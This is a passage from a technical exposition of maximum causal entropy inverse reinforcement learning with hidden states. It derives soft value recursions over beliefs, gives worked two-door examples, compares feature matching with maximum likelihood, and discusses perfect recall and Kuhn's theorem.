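It is also the value of the future. From the next history $h'$ onwards, the demonstrator can expect reward and entropy worth $\sum_a\pi(a\mid h')\,[Q_{t+1}(h',a)-\log\pi(a\mid h')]$. The bracket equals $V_{t+1}(h')$ for every action, so the sum does too. This turns the long expectation in $Q_t$ into a single step:

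$$Q_t(h_t,a_t)=\theta\cdot\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)+\sum_o P(o\mid h_t,a_t)\,V_{t+1}(h_t,a_t,o),$$

with $V_{T+1}=0$. The learner starts from the longest histories and works backwards.

Dividing by $\rho(h_t)$ requires $\rho(h_t)>0$. The exponential gives every action a positive probability, so $\rho(h_t)=0$ only if $h_t$ contains an observation that the model rules out. The policy's choices after such histories have no effect.

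A zero derivative alone does not guarantee a maximum, and the problem is not convex in the separate action probabilities. One can settle the matter directly. Let $J(\pi')$ be the expected reward plus causal entropy of some other policy $\pi'$. Replace each reward by $Q_t$ minus the expected $V_{t+1}$, and each $Q_t$ by $V_t+\log\pi$. The values cancel from one step to the next, as they did in the proof of the log-loss guarantee, and what remains is

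$$J(\pi')=\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(h_1)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is the relative entropy, which is zero if $p=q$ and positive otherwise. Every other policy therefore scores lower than $\pi$, unless it differs from $\pi$ only at histories it never reaches.

### Why the belief is enough

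The recursion needs one table entry for every history, which is impractical beyond a few steps, but many of the entries are equal. If each feature depends only on the current state and action, then any two histories of the same length that lead to the same belief have the same soft values and action probabilities.

The proof goes backwards through time. At the last step, $Q_T(h,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, which contains the history only through the belief $b$. So histories with equal beliefs have equal $Q_T$, and hence equal $V_T$ and equal probabilities. Now suppose that the claim holds at step $t+1$, and take two histories at step $t$ with the same belief $b$. For any action $a$:

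- the expected immediate reward is the same, by the argument just given;
- each observation $o$ has the same probability, because $P(o\mid h,a)$ is the denominator of the belief update and depends only on $b$ and $a$;
- after $o$, the two updated beliefs are the same, so by assumption the two values $V_{t+1}$ are the same.

So $Q_t$ is the same for both histories, and the claim holds at step $t$.

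The optimisation allows any policy on full histories, but the best one depends only on the current belief and the time, so the learner doesn't need to assume that the demonstrator chooses actions based on beliefs. The time matters because a demonstrator with one step left has less to gain from information than one with ten.

Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for the economists' version of the model, in which the factors that the researcher cannot see are random extra rewards, one for each action. The belief and the latest observation are enough for the decision, provided the extra rewards give no information about the hidden state beyond what the latest observation gives. This condition would fail if, for example, a mechanic smelled burning that the researcher could not observe,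 because the smell is evidence about the hidden state.

The result can conflict with how people behave. If the two-door demonstrator listens twice before opening a door and hears the tiger once on each side, the belief returns to 0.5 in either order. The model therefore gives both histories the same action probabilities. A real listener might well trust the latest sound more, and no weights on the problem's three features can reproduce that.

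A learner who suspects such an effect can add a feature that counts how often the demonstrator opens the door opposite the latest sound. But this feature depends on more than the tiger's position and the current action, so the proof no longer applies. Enlarging the state until the feature depends only on the current state and action fixes this. Here the state becomes the pair of the tiger's position and the latest sound, and two histories count as equivalent only if they agree on both the belief and the sound. Chang and colleagues let the reward depend on the latest observation, so they have to track it alongside the belief.

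How much computation this adds depends on the feature. If a mechanic dislikes repeating a test, the state must include a list of the tests already done. The mechanic knows this list, so it multiplies the number of cases but adds no uncertainty. The computation grows more if the feature depends on something hidden in the past, such as whether the mechanic replaced the part that originally failed. The hidden state must then include the original fault, and the belief must cover every combination of original and current faults. If a feature depends on the whole history in an arbitrary way, the enlarged state is the history itself, so enlarging the state does not simplify the problem.

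### The soft Bellman equation over beliefs

Write $b^{a,o}$ for the belief that follows from $b$ after action $a$ and observation $o$. With beliefs in place of histories, the recursion is

$$Q_t(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t+1}(b^{a,o}),$$

$$V_t(b)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(b,a),\qquad \pi_t(a\mid b)=\exp\big(Q_t(b,a)-V_t(b)\big).$$

The log-sum-exp covers only the actions. Observations enter through an ordinary average, because the demonstrator chooses what to do but not what to hear.

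*Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (Delecki, Wray and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equation for planning, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the entropy. The value is $\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(b,a)/\lambda)$, which approaches the ordinary maximum as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. Inverse reinforcement learning can fix $\lambda=1$ without loss, because dividing $\lambda$ by three has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying all the reward weights by three.

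For problems without a last step, one discounts later rewards and later entropies by the same factor $\gamma<1$ and drops the time index:

$$V(b)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\sum_s b(s)\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big).$$

$V$ now appears on both sides, so we start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ at every belief. Averaging over observations cannot enlarge the difference, and the discount shrinks it to at most $\gamma d$. The log-sum-exp cannot enlarge it either, since raising every $Q$ by the same amount raises $V$ by exactly that amount. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and there is exactly one solution. With $\gamma=0.9$, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. Chang and colleagues prove this for a general distribution of the random extras. *Point-Based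 POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2005) describes the ordinary equation, which uses a maximum instead of the log-sum-exp and has the same property.

The entropy must be discounted here. Otherwise, a demonstrator who chose forever among $k$ equally good actions would collect $\log k$ at every step, and the total would be infinite. With the discount, the total from entropy is at most $\log k/(1-\gamma)$.

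The name "entropy-regularized POMDP" is a trap, since it also covers a problem with the opposite sign. Molloy and Nair (2021), in *Entropy-Regularized Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, want controllers whose observations and actions take few bits to store, so they penalise the joint entropy of the two sequences. They show that this entropy splits into two causal parts,

$$H(O,A)=H(O\,\|\,A)+H(A\,\|\,O),$$

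up to the indexing of the final step. The part for the actions is never negative and is zero for a deterministic policy. Molloy and Nair can therefore restrict their search to deterministic policies, whereas the maximum causal entropy model rewards exactly the randomness that they remove.

### Solving the two-door problem

After a sound from either side, the opposite door is worth 1.1 and the other −3.1, so the soft value is

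$$V_2=\log\big(e^{1.1}+e^{-3.1}\big)\approx1.115,$$

and the demonstrator opens the safer-looking door with probability $e^{1.1-1.115}\approx0.985$. Listening has a reward of −0.5 and leads to one of these two equivalent situations, so at step one $Q(\text{listen})=-0.5+1.115=0.615$. Each door is worth −1. The soft value at the start is

$$V_1=\log\big(e^{0.615}+2e^{-1}\big)\approx0.950.$$

| Situation | Action | $Q$ | Probability |
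|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sound | Listen | 0.615 | 71.5% |
| | Open the left door | −1 | 14.2% |
| | Open the right door | −1 | 14.2% |
| After a sound | Open the opposite door | 1.1 | 98.5% |
| | Open the door on the sound's side | −3.1 | 1.5% |

An optimal demonstrator always listens and always trusts the sound. It finds the safe door in 85 percent of runs and earns an average reward of 0.6. The soft demonstrator finds the safe door in 74 percent of runs and earns an average of 0.10, but its causal entropy of 0.85 nats brings its soft objective to 0.950. The optimal policy has zero causal entropy, so its soft objective is 0.6. The shortfall of 0.35 is the relative entropy from the formula above, $-\log(0.715\times0.985)$.

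Nearly all the soft demonstrator's losses come from not listening. It would seem odd for a person who almost never misuses the sound to skip listening more than a quarter of the time. In the model, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much value it loses, whatever the kind of decision. Opening a door straight away loses 1.615, while opening the wrong door after a sound loses 4.2. If all three weights were three times as large, the demonstrator would listen 98.4 percent of the time.

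### Convexity and the value of information

The recursion gives a value for every belief, and the shape of this function matters for computation. For ordinary planning, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, with a finite number of steps left, the optimal value is a convex function of the belief made of finitely many linear pieces.

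Kaelbling and colleagues explain this with policy trees. A policy tree is a plan that specifies an action to take now, an action for each observation that might follow, and so on to the end. Each plan has an expected total reward for each possible true state. The demonstrator does not know the state, so it averages these totals, weighted by its belief, which makes the plan's value linear in the belief. The optimal value at each belief is the value of the best plan there, so the optimal value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions and is therefore convex and piecewise linear.

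In the two-door problem there are six plans at the start: open the left door, open the right door, or listen and then follow one of four rules for using the sound. Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the left door is worth $2-6b$, and opening the right door is worth $6b-4$. Listening and then trusting the sound is worth 0.6 for every $b$. No other plan is ever best. The ordinary value, as a function of $b$, therefore consists of three line segments, and the best plan changes at $b=0.233$ and $b=0.767$.

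Much of this survives in the soft model. Let a plan now contain probabilities for the actions instead of single actions. For a fixed plan $p$ of this kind and a true state $s$, let $\alpha_p(s)$ be the expected total of reward minus log action probability. The value of the plan under belief $b$ is still linear, because the plan's probabilities stay fixed while the belief only reweights the histories:

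$$V_p(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s),\qquad V(b)=\max_p V_p(b).$$

The pointwise maximum of any collection of linear functions, even an infinite one, is convex, so the soft value is convex. The one-step version of this argument is the standard identity that $\log\sum_a\exp Q(a)$ is the maximum of $\sum_a p(a)\,[Q(a)-\log p(a)]$ over all distributions $p$. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) states this identity in terms of convex conjugates.

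The flat pieces are gone, however. There are infinitely many randomised plans, and the best one changes a little with every change in the belief. In the two-door problem, when only the choice of door remains,

$$V(b)=\log\big(e^{2-6b}+e^{6b-4}\big),\qquad V''(b)=\frac{36}{\cosh^2(6b-3)}.$$

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so the curve has no straight segment and no finite set of lines can reproduce it. The exception is a problem in which the hidden state does not affect the differences in value between actions. The best action probabilities are then the same at every belief, and the value is linear.

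This removes the exact representation that classical POMDP algorithms rely on, but the soft value can still be approximated with tangents. Delecki and colleagues compute the gradient of the log-sum-exp at selected beliefs. Each gradient defines a linear function that touches the soft value at one belief and lies below it elsewhere. The gap can be large. The tangent at $b=0.5$ is a horizontal line at −0.307, while the soft value at $b=0.85$ is 1.115.

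*Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) notes that the entropy term makes the Bellman operator smooth, so small changes in the $Q$ values have a gradual effect where an ordinary maximum would have a kink. This helps when fitting reward weights by gradient methods. Convexity can still be used to check or constrain an approximation, much as *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses the convexity of the ordinary optimal value in deep reinforcement learning.

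With $k$ actions and $n$ decisions left, the soft value is at least the ordinary optimal value, because the optimal policy is one of the candidates. It exceeds the ordinary optimal value by at most $n\log k$, the maximum entropy of any policy.

Convexity has a direct meaning for information. Before a free observation arrives, the average of the beliefs it might lead to is the current belief. For a convex function, the average value at those later beliefs is at least the value at their average:

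$$\sum_o P(o)\,V(b^{o})\;\ge\;V\Big(\sum_o P(o)\,b^{o}\Big)=V(b).$$

A free observation never lowers the soft value, because the demonstrator can ignore it and keep the same action probabilities, and therefore the same expected reward and entropy.

For the choice of door, the soft value is −0.307 without a sound and 1.115 with one, so the sound is worth 1.42. An optimal demonstrator would gain 2.1, from −1 to 1.1. The soft demonstrator gains almost as much expected reward, 2.04, but loses 0.62 nats of entropy because it no longer has a reason to choose at random. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an action that reduces uncertainty is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it. Because of the entropy term, the soft demonstrator in this example would give up less reward for the sound than an optimal one would.

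### A bonus for every remaining decision

There is also an effect in the opposite direction, because each decision can add up to $\log k$ to the objective through its entropy, and an episode that ends early forgoes what later decisions would have added. If every reward is zero, a demonstrator with $n$ decisions left and $k$ actions at each has a soft value of $n\log k$, while one whose episode has ended has a value of zero. The soft demonstrator therefore tends to prolong episodes even when doing so earns no reward.

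*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) builds a theory of behaviour on this tendency. Its agents have no external reward and seek only to maximise the entropy of their future actions and states. The value function is again a log-sum-exp over beliefs. Terminal states have a value of zero because the agent cannot generate any more entropy there, and this is its only reason to avoid dying.

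Anyone studying information gathering has to watch for this effect, because gathering information usually takes time. Suppose the sound in the two-door problem is pure noise, equally likely to come from either side. Listening then has a reward of −0.5, gives the demonstrator no information and leaves it to pick a door worth −1. Under ordinary planning, listening is worth −1.5 and opening a door at once is worth −1, so the demonstrator never listens. In the soft model, the extra choice between two equally good doors adds $\log2\approx0.693$, which raises the value of listening to −0.807. The soft demonstrator therefore listens 38 percent of the time, more often than it opens either particular door, and an observer might mistake this for curiosity.

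If every run has the same number of decisions and the same number of options at each step, a fixed bonus per decision is harmless because it raises all the values equally. When runs can end early, the bonus matters, and its size depends on a convention that authors do not always state. Some measure entropy relative to uniform choice, which subtracts $\log k$ at every decision, so choosing at random adds nothing and choosing consistently lowers the value. The economists' version can instead add a constant. Chang and colleagues use standard extreme value shocks, for which the value at each decision is the log-sum-exp plus Euler's constant, about 0.577, which is the mean of a shock.

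The learner often cannot detect the difference from the record. In the two-door problem, each act of listening adds exactly one decision, so changing the weight on listening can offset any change in the bonus. For example, a demonstrator in the original problem, where the sound is informative, listens 71.5 percent of the time and then trusts the sound 98.5 percent of the time. If the weights for the two doors stay at 2 and −4, the weight on listening is −0.5 with plain causal entropy, +0.19 with entropy relative to uniform choice, and −1.08 with standard extreme value shocks. All three versions predict the same behaviour, but the demonstrator likes listening only in the second.

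## Estimating the reward from recorded actions and observations

The recursion over beliefs computes a policy from the reward weights $\theta$. To estimate $\theta$, the learner looks for the weights whose policy fits the record. Suppose the record consists of $N$ runs, each listing every observation the demonstrator received and every action it took. Suppose also that the learner knows the dynamics, the sensor model and the demonstrator's initial belief, so only $\theta$ is unknown.

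### The fitting loop

Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by gradient steps. With hidden states, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start each run at the initial belief and apply the belief update to the recorded actions and observations in turn. This gives a belief $b_t$ for every recorded decision.
2. Average the features under these beliefs, add them up within each run, and average over the runs:
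$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\sum_s b^i_t(s)\,\phi(s,a^i_t).$$
3. Solve the forward problem for the current weights $\theta$.
4. Compute the feature expectation $c_\theta$ of the resulting policy.
5. Change the weights to $\theta+\alpha(\hat c-c_\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size, and go back to step 3 until the difference is negligible.

The learner does steps 1 and 2 only once, because neither depends on the weights. Step 4 works forwards in time. If the policy reaches history $h$ with probability $\rho(h)$, it reaches the next history $(h,a,o)$ with probability $\rho(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)\,P(o\mid h,a)$. Summing $\rho(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\bar\phi(h,a)$ over all histories and actions gives $c_\theta$. When there are too many histories to list, the learner can simulate runs and average their features instead.

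Take 100 runs of the two-door problem in which the demonstrator listens 72 times and trusts the sound in 71 of them. The loop starts with all weights at zero and uses a step size of 1:

| Average per run | Listens | Safe door | Tiger's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| Policy at zero weights | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Policy after one update | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.467 |

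The first update gives weights of 0.22, 0.245 and −0.245. The loop eventually settles at −0.51 for listening, 3.04 for the safe door and −3.04 for the tiger's door. The true weights were −0.5, 2 and −4. Only the difference between the two door weights affects behaviour, because every run opens exactly one door and adding the same number to both weights changes nothing. The estimated difference is 6.09, close to the true 6.

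Gradient ascent is slow near the end. If the demonstrator's listening rate stays fixed, raising the difference from 6 to 7 adds only about 0.004 safe doors per run, so the gradient there is tiny.

Economists use the same nested design. Rawat and Rust describe the nested fixed point algorithm, in which an outer loop adjusts the parameters and an inner loop solves the planning problem for each trial value. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) replace the full inner solution with a single policy improvement step between weight updates. They prove that, when states are visible, this method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. When states are hidden, the inner loop takes by far the most computation, as a later section discusses.

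### Why beliefs can replace the unseen states

The demonstrator's feature expectation concerns true states, which the learner never sees. The law of total expectation connects it to the averages in step 2:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_t,a_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s P(s_t=s\mid h_t,a_t)\,\phi(s,a_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the expectation of $\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)$ provided that $P(s_t=s\mid h_t,a_t)=b_t(s)$, meaning that the action gives no information about the state beyond what is in the history. This holds for any demonstrator who chooses actions based only on the history, even if the choices are random or poor.

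Averages taken under the learner's belief can be wrong when the demonstrator has private information. Suppose the demonstrator can see the tiger's tail sticking out under its door, but the record omits this observation. The demonstrator never listens and always opens the safe door. The learner's belief stays at 0.5, so each run counts as half an opening of the safe door and half an opening of the tiger's door. Starting from zero, the loop never moves the door weights, and it lowers the weight on listening without limit. The estimated reward therefore penalizes listening but not opening the tiger's door. Djeumou and colleagues use the same belief averages, with a discount factor, and the averages can be wrong in this way when their experts have more information than the learner.

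An error in the sensor model also distorts the estimated weights. Suppose the demonstrator hears correctly 95 percent of the time, but the learner assumes 85 percent. If the true reward difference between the doors is 6, the learner estimates 7.7, because it attributes the effect of more accurate hearing to a stronger dislike of the tiger.

Replacing each belief with its most likely state can overstate how often the demonstrator opens the safe door. After a sound from the left, opening the right door would count as 1 safe door instead of 0.85. A demonstrator who always listened and trusted the sound would then appear to find the safe door every time, which no policy can do with such a poor signal.

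### Feature matching and maximum likelihood

The learner could instead choose the weights $\theta$ that give the recorded actions the highest probability. The dynamics and sensor probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so this means maximising $\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ over the record.

Much of the literature treats maximizing the likelihood as the same problem as feature matching. Ziebart and colleagues, and Rawat and Rust, compute the gradient of the likelihood as the difference between recorded and expected features. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* presents maximum likelihood as an alternative problem whose solution satisfies the feature constraint. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the two problems are duals with the same optimal value. However, their theorem averages over the demonstrator's true distribution of runs, which a learner with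 a finite record does not have. Gleave and Toyer point out that the two problems are not equivalent on a finite sample, because the frequencies of recorded transitions do not exactly match the dynamics' probabilities.

With hidden states, one can write down the discrepancy. Let $F_t(h)$ be the expected total of $\bar\phi$ from history $h$ onwards under $\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the log-sum-exp shows that $F_t$ is the gradient of the soft value $V_t$. Differentiating the expression for $\log P(A\,\|\,O)$ from the proof of the log-loss guarantee then gives

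$$\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(A\,\|\,O)=\sum_t\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)-F_1(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]-F_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\Big).$$

If nothing informative arrives before the first action, $F_1(h_1)$ is just $c_\theta$. The first two terms are then recorded minus expected features, the gradient that the fitting loop uses. The last sum comes from the luck of the observations. Each of its terms is what the policy could expect to collect before an observation arrived, minus what it could expect afterwards. The mean of each term is zero, whatever policy the demonstrator follows, and the average over runs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. (An informative observation before the first action adds a similar term.)

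Chang and colleagues write the same gradient in a form that makes its meaning plainer:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta Q(h,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta Q(h,a').$$

It compares the chosen action with the alternatives at a history that really occurred. How likely that history was has no effect.

In the original two-door problem, the luck term is exactly zero because a sound from either side leaves the demonstrator with the same prospects. The term becomes nonzero if the tiger is on the left 70 percent of the time and the demonstrator must listen before choosing. Sounds from the left then occur in 64 percent of runs and are more useful, since they confirm what was already likely. The door opposite the sound is safe with probability 0.93 after a sound from the left, compared with 0.71 after a sound from the right.

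Suppose that 67 of 100 recorded sounds come from the left instead of the expected 64, and that after each kind of sound the demonstrator chooses in exactly the proportions that a door difference of 6 implies. Maximum likelihood recovers 6, but feature matching gives 7.5 because the extra useful sounds raise the recorded number of safe doors, and the loop fits this increase by raising its estimate of the demonstrator's preference for the safe door. With 70 sounds from the left, the recorded average is higher than any policy's expected average, so the estimate grows without limit. About one record in eight has 70 or more sounds from the left.

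Computing both sides of the constraint with the same model, as Ziebart and colleagues suggest, also solves this problem. In this example, that means estimating how often the demonstrator trusts each kind of sound and weighting the two estimates by 64 and 36, which again gives 6. In longer problems, most histories occur once or never, which leaves little data for estimating these frequencies, so maximum likelihood is more practical. Rawat and Rust add that maximum likelihood has the usual large-sample efficiency when the model is correct. Feature matching still has the worst-case log-loss guarantee, and its objective is easier to optimize.

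### Convexity and regularisation

The fitting loop is gradient descent on the dual function

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(h_1)\big]-\theta\cdot\hat c,$$

whose gradient is $c_\theta-\hat c$. The first term is the largest value of causal entropy plus $\theta$ times the feature expectation that any policy can reach. For a fixed policy this quantity is linear in $\theta$, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. So $g$ is convex, and gradient descent with a suitable step size cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

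The argument requires a reward that is linear in the weights, fixed dynamics and an exact solution to the forward problem. It holds even if the record is small or unrepresentative, because $\hat c$ enters only through a linear term. The argument fails for a neural network reward because it is not linear in the weights. Gleave and Toyer say that such rewards still appear to work well in practice but lack the maximum entropy justification. Chang and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards and guarantee only that their likelihood algorithm approaches a stationary point.

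Even with a linear reward, the likelihood of a finite record need not be concave. Suppose that listening in the two-door problem works only half the time, giving an accurate sound when it works and silence when it doesn't. The record is a single run in which the demonstrator listens, hears nothing and opens a door at random. With a weight of −0.5 on listening, the probability of choosing to listen is 0.38 if the demonstrator is indifferent between safety and the tiger, and 0.66 if the reward for safety exceeds the reward for the tiger by 6. It is also 0.66 if the difference is −6, because the sound is just as useful to someone who wants to meet the tiger. The likelihood therefore has a minimum at a difference of zero. Feature matching nevertheless sets the difference to zero, because a random door counts as half safe and half not. It does not use the evidence in the decision to listen, which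 shows that the demonstrator cares which door they open but not which one they want. As the record grows, the luck term averages out, and the log-likelihood per run approaches a concave function.

A convex function can be flat in some direction or decrease without reaching a minimum. The two-door dual stays constant when both door weights change by the same amount, and it has no minimum if the demonstrator trusts the sound every time. Even when the demonstrator doesn't always trust the sound, a single run can change the estimate a lot. The estimated difference between the door weights is 6.1 if the demonstrator trusts 71 of 72 sounds, and 5.1 if the demonstrator trusts 70.

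Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, to the dual. The sum has exactly one minimum, and it is finite. Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\hat c-c_\theta=\lambda\theta,$$

so the policy no longer matches the features exactly and misses by more on features with larger weights. Ziebart and colleagues justify this by the uncertainty of averages taken from small samples.

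The penalty can strongly affect the estimated reward. If the demonstrator trusts all 72 sounds, the estimated difference is 7.0 with $\lambda=0.001$ and 4.4 with $\lambda=0.01$. The penalty also makes the door weights equal and opposite, regardless of the demonstrator's behavior. A learner can choose $\lambda$ by checking how well the fitted policy predicts runs left out of the fit, but a demonstrator who never errs gives little information about how much an error would reduce the reward.

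We can estimate some quantities without the weights, such as the difference in value between two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that, when states are visible, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities can serve as a substitute reward. It is generally not the true reward, but it gives the same difference in value between any two policies under the same dynamics. The same holds when histories replace visible states. In the original two-door problem, always listening and trusting the sound has an expected total log probability of −0.35, and opening a door at random has −1.95. The difference of 1.6 equals the difference between their true expected rewards, 0.6 and −1. The paper also gives confidence intervals for such quantities. Extending this approach to hidden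 states would require good estimates of the action probabilities after each relevant history.

### The vehicle diagnosis experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method for hidden states on simulated car repairs. They represented the hidden state with a network of vehicle faults that Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse published in 1994. Every variable has two values, working or not working, except the battery's age. The probability that the battery has failed rises exponentially with its age. The other links are deterministic, and a part fails whenever any component it depends on fails.

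At each step the mechanic either tests or repairs a component. A test reveals whether the component works. A repair makes it work and may also restore the components that depend on it. As in the earlier mechanic example, the features are the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken.

To produce the demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues fixed a set of weights and computed the optimal policy. They drew faults from the network, conditional on the engine not starting, and continued each run until the vehicle worked. At each step they added Gaussian noise to the expected future value of every action, and the simulated mechanic took the action with the highest noisy value. The fitted model assumes slightly different behaviour, since its soft policy corresponds to adding extreme value noise to soft values. The test therefore includes some of the mismatch between model and behaviour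 that a learner would face with real mechanics.

The baseline was a Markov model that uses no information about faults or goals. It assigns probabilities to actions based on how often they occurred in the training data, with small pseudo-counts so that unseen actions keep some probability. Ziebart and colleagues measured the share of actions that each model predicted wrongly and its perplexity, which is based on log loss. In its usual form, a perplexity of 4 is as bad as guessing evenly among four actions.

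Across training sets of different sizes, the maximum causal entropy model consistently did better than the Markov model on both measures, even with a tenth of the training data. As the training set grew, its error rate soon reached the lowest level that the randomness in the simulated mechanics allowed.

The causal model needs less data because it starts with the complete fault network and has to learn only how the mechanic weighs cost, profit and time, while the Markov model has to learn from examples what mechanics do. The experiment shows that a correct model of the vehicle and of planning greatly reduces the data needed. It is weaker evidence for causal entropy itself, because Ziebart and colleagues did not compare it here with another method that used the same network, such as a classifier that predicts actions from the filtered beliefs. The mechanics were also simulated, and a real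 learner would rarely have an exact fault network. Tests always gave the true status of a component, without sensor noise, so the experiment could not distinguish $H(A\,\|\,O)$ from $H(A\,\|\,S)$.

The reported measures assess predicted actions, not how close the estimated weights were to the true ones. Chang and colleagues did check parameter accuracy in a simulation of bus engine replacement, using the economists' version of the model. From 100 decisions for each of 3,000 simulated buses, they recovered every cost parameter to within 0.012, including a replacement cost of 9.243, while also estimating the hidden dynamics. The simulated operators followed exactly the kind of policy that the estimation method assumes.

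## Perfect recall and what fails without it

The soft value recursion and the fitting loop let each action depend on the whole history, which assumes that the demonstrator still has that history, or at least the belief computed from it, when it acts. Game theorists call this condition *perfect recall*. Ziebart and colleagues impose it on all their models. They define it in a footnote as the requirement that the demonstrator observe at later decisions whatever it observed at earlier ones, except for irrelevant variables.

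A forgotten variable is "irrelevant" here if the variables the demonstrator does observe d-separate it from later rewards. D-separation is a test on a diagram of variables and arrows. A variable that passes gives no further information about later rewards to someone who knows the observed variables.

Because of this exception, a driver who can see the whole state may forget the roads already taken. A demonstrator who can't see the whole state may likewise forget individual observations and keep only the belief, once the problem is rewritten as an MDP over beliefs. But what counts as irrelevant, and so what the demonstrator has to remember, depends on the features the learner picks. A mechanic who forgets which tests are done but remembers what they revealed about the faults has perfect recall if every test costs the same, but not if repeating a test costs extra.

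Perfect recall requires access to information, wherever it is stored. For example, a doctor who rereads the patient's chart before each decision has perfect recall of everything on the chart.

### Policies as solutions of linear equations

The hidden-state problem is convex in the product $P(A\,\|\,O)$, and perfect recall is the reason. Let $x(h_t,a_t)$ be the product of the action probabilities up to and including step $t$:

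$$x(h_t,a_t)=\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(a_\tau\mid h_\tau).$$

These numbers are never negative, and they satisfy

$$\sum_{a_t}x(h_t,a_t)=x(h_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

with 1 on the right-hand side at the first step. There is one such equation for every possible observation $o_t$, but $o_t$ does not appear on the right. This is how the equations stop an observation from influencing earlier actions.

Conversely, any non-negative numbers that solve the equations describe a policy. To recover it, divide:

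$$P(a_t\mid h_t)=\frac{x(h_t,a_t)}{x(h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the demonstrator never gets that far and the choice doesn't matter.

The two-door problem has seven numbers and three equations. The numbers for listening, opening the left door and opening the right door add up to one. After each of the two sounds, the numbers for the two doors add up to the number for listening.

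Now let $w(o,a)$ be the environment's part of the probability of a run, which the learner knows. For complete runs, $x$ is the same as $P(A\,\|\,O)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{o,a}w(o,a)\,x(o,a)\sum_t\bar\phi(h_t,a_t),$$

$$H(A\,\|\,O)=-\sum_{o,a}w(o,a)\,x(o,a)\log x(o,a).$$

The first expression is linear in $x$, and the second is strictly concave because $-x\log x$ is. A strictly concave function on a convex polytope has only one maximum, so the maximum causal entropy policy is unique, except for its choices after observations that the model rules out.

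Convexity also means that averaging the $x$ of two policies gives the $x$ of a policy. This averaged policy behaves like a demonstrator who tosses a coin at the start and follows one of the two policies throughout. To match that behavior without the coin, a demonstrator has to average the two policies' action probabilities at each step, weighting each policy by how likely it was to have produced the actions so far. The demonstrator can do this only if it remembers those actions.

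Information theorists also study causally conditioned distributions in channels with feedback, where the sender's symbols correspond to actions. *Directed Information on Abstract Spaces* (2013) proves that these distributions form a convex set even for infinite sequences.

### Kuhn's theorem and the sequence form

Game theorists distinguish two ways of acting at random. In a *mixed strategy*, a player picks a complete deterministic plan at random before the game and then follows it. In a *behavioural strategy*, the player randomises separately at each decision, as all the policies discussed so far do. Under Kuhn's theorem, published in 1953, if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that leads to each outcome with the same probability.

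Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, quote Kuhn's definition of perfect recall, under which a player may "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". They also credit Kuhn with the converse, that the equivalence holds only under perfect recall, and note that most textbooks omit it. That credit may be misplaced, because Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND memorandum dated January of that year, attributes to Kuhn only the result that perfect recall implies the equivalence, and then proves the converse.

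The record cannot show whether a mechanic decided on a full procedure before opening the bonnet or chose each test on the spot. By the theorem, a mechanic with perfect recall who chooses each test on the spot can produce any pattern of behaviour that one who decides in advance can. The learner therefore need only consider policies that choose step by step.

The numbers $x(h_t,a_t)$ also have a counterpart in game theory. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed the *sequence form*, which describes a player by the probabilities of sequences of choices instead of whole plans. There can be far fewer sequences than plans. In a simplified poker game of Kuhn's, mentioned in von Stengel's lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, a player can face 13 distinguishable situations. With two moves in each, there are 8,192 plans but only 27 sequences,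 counting the empty one.

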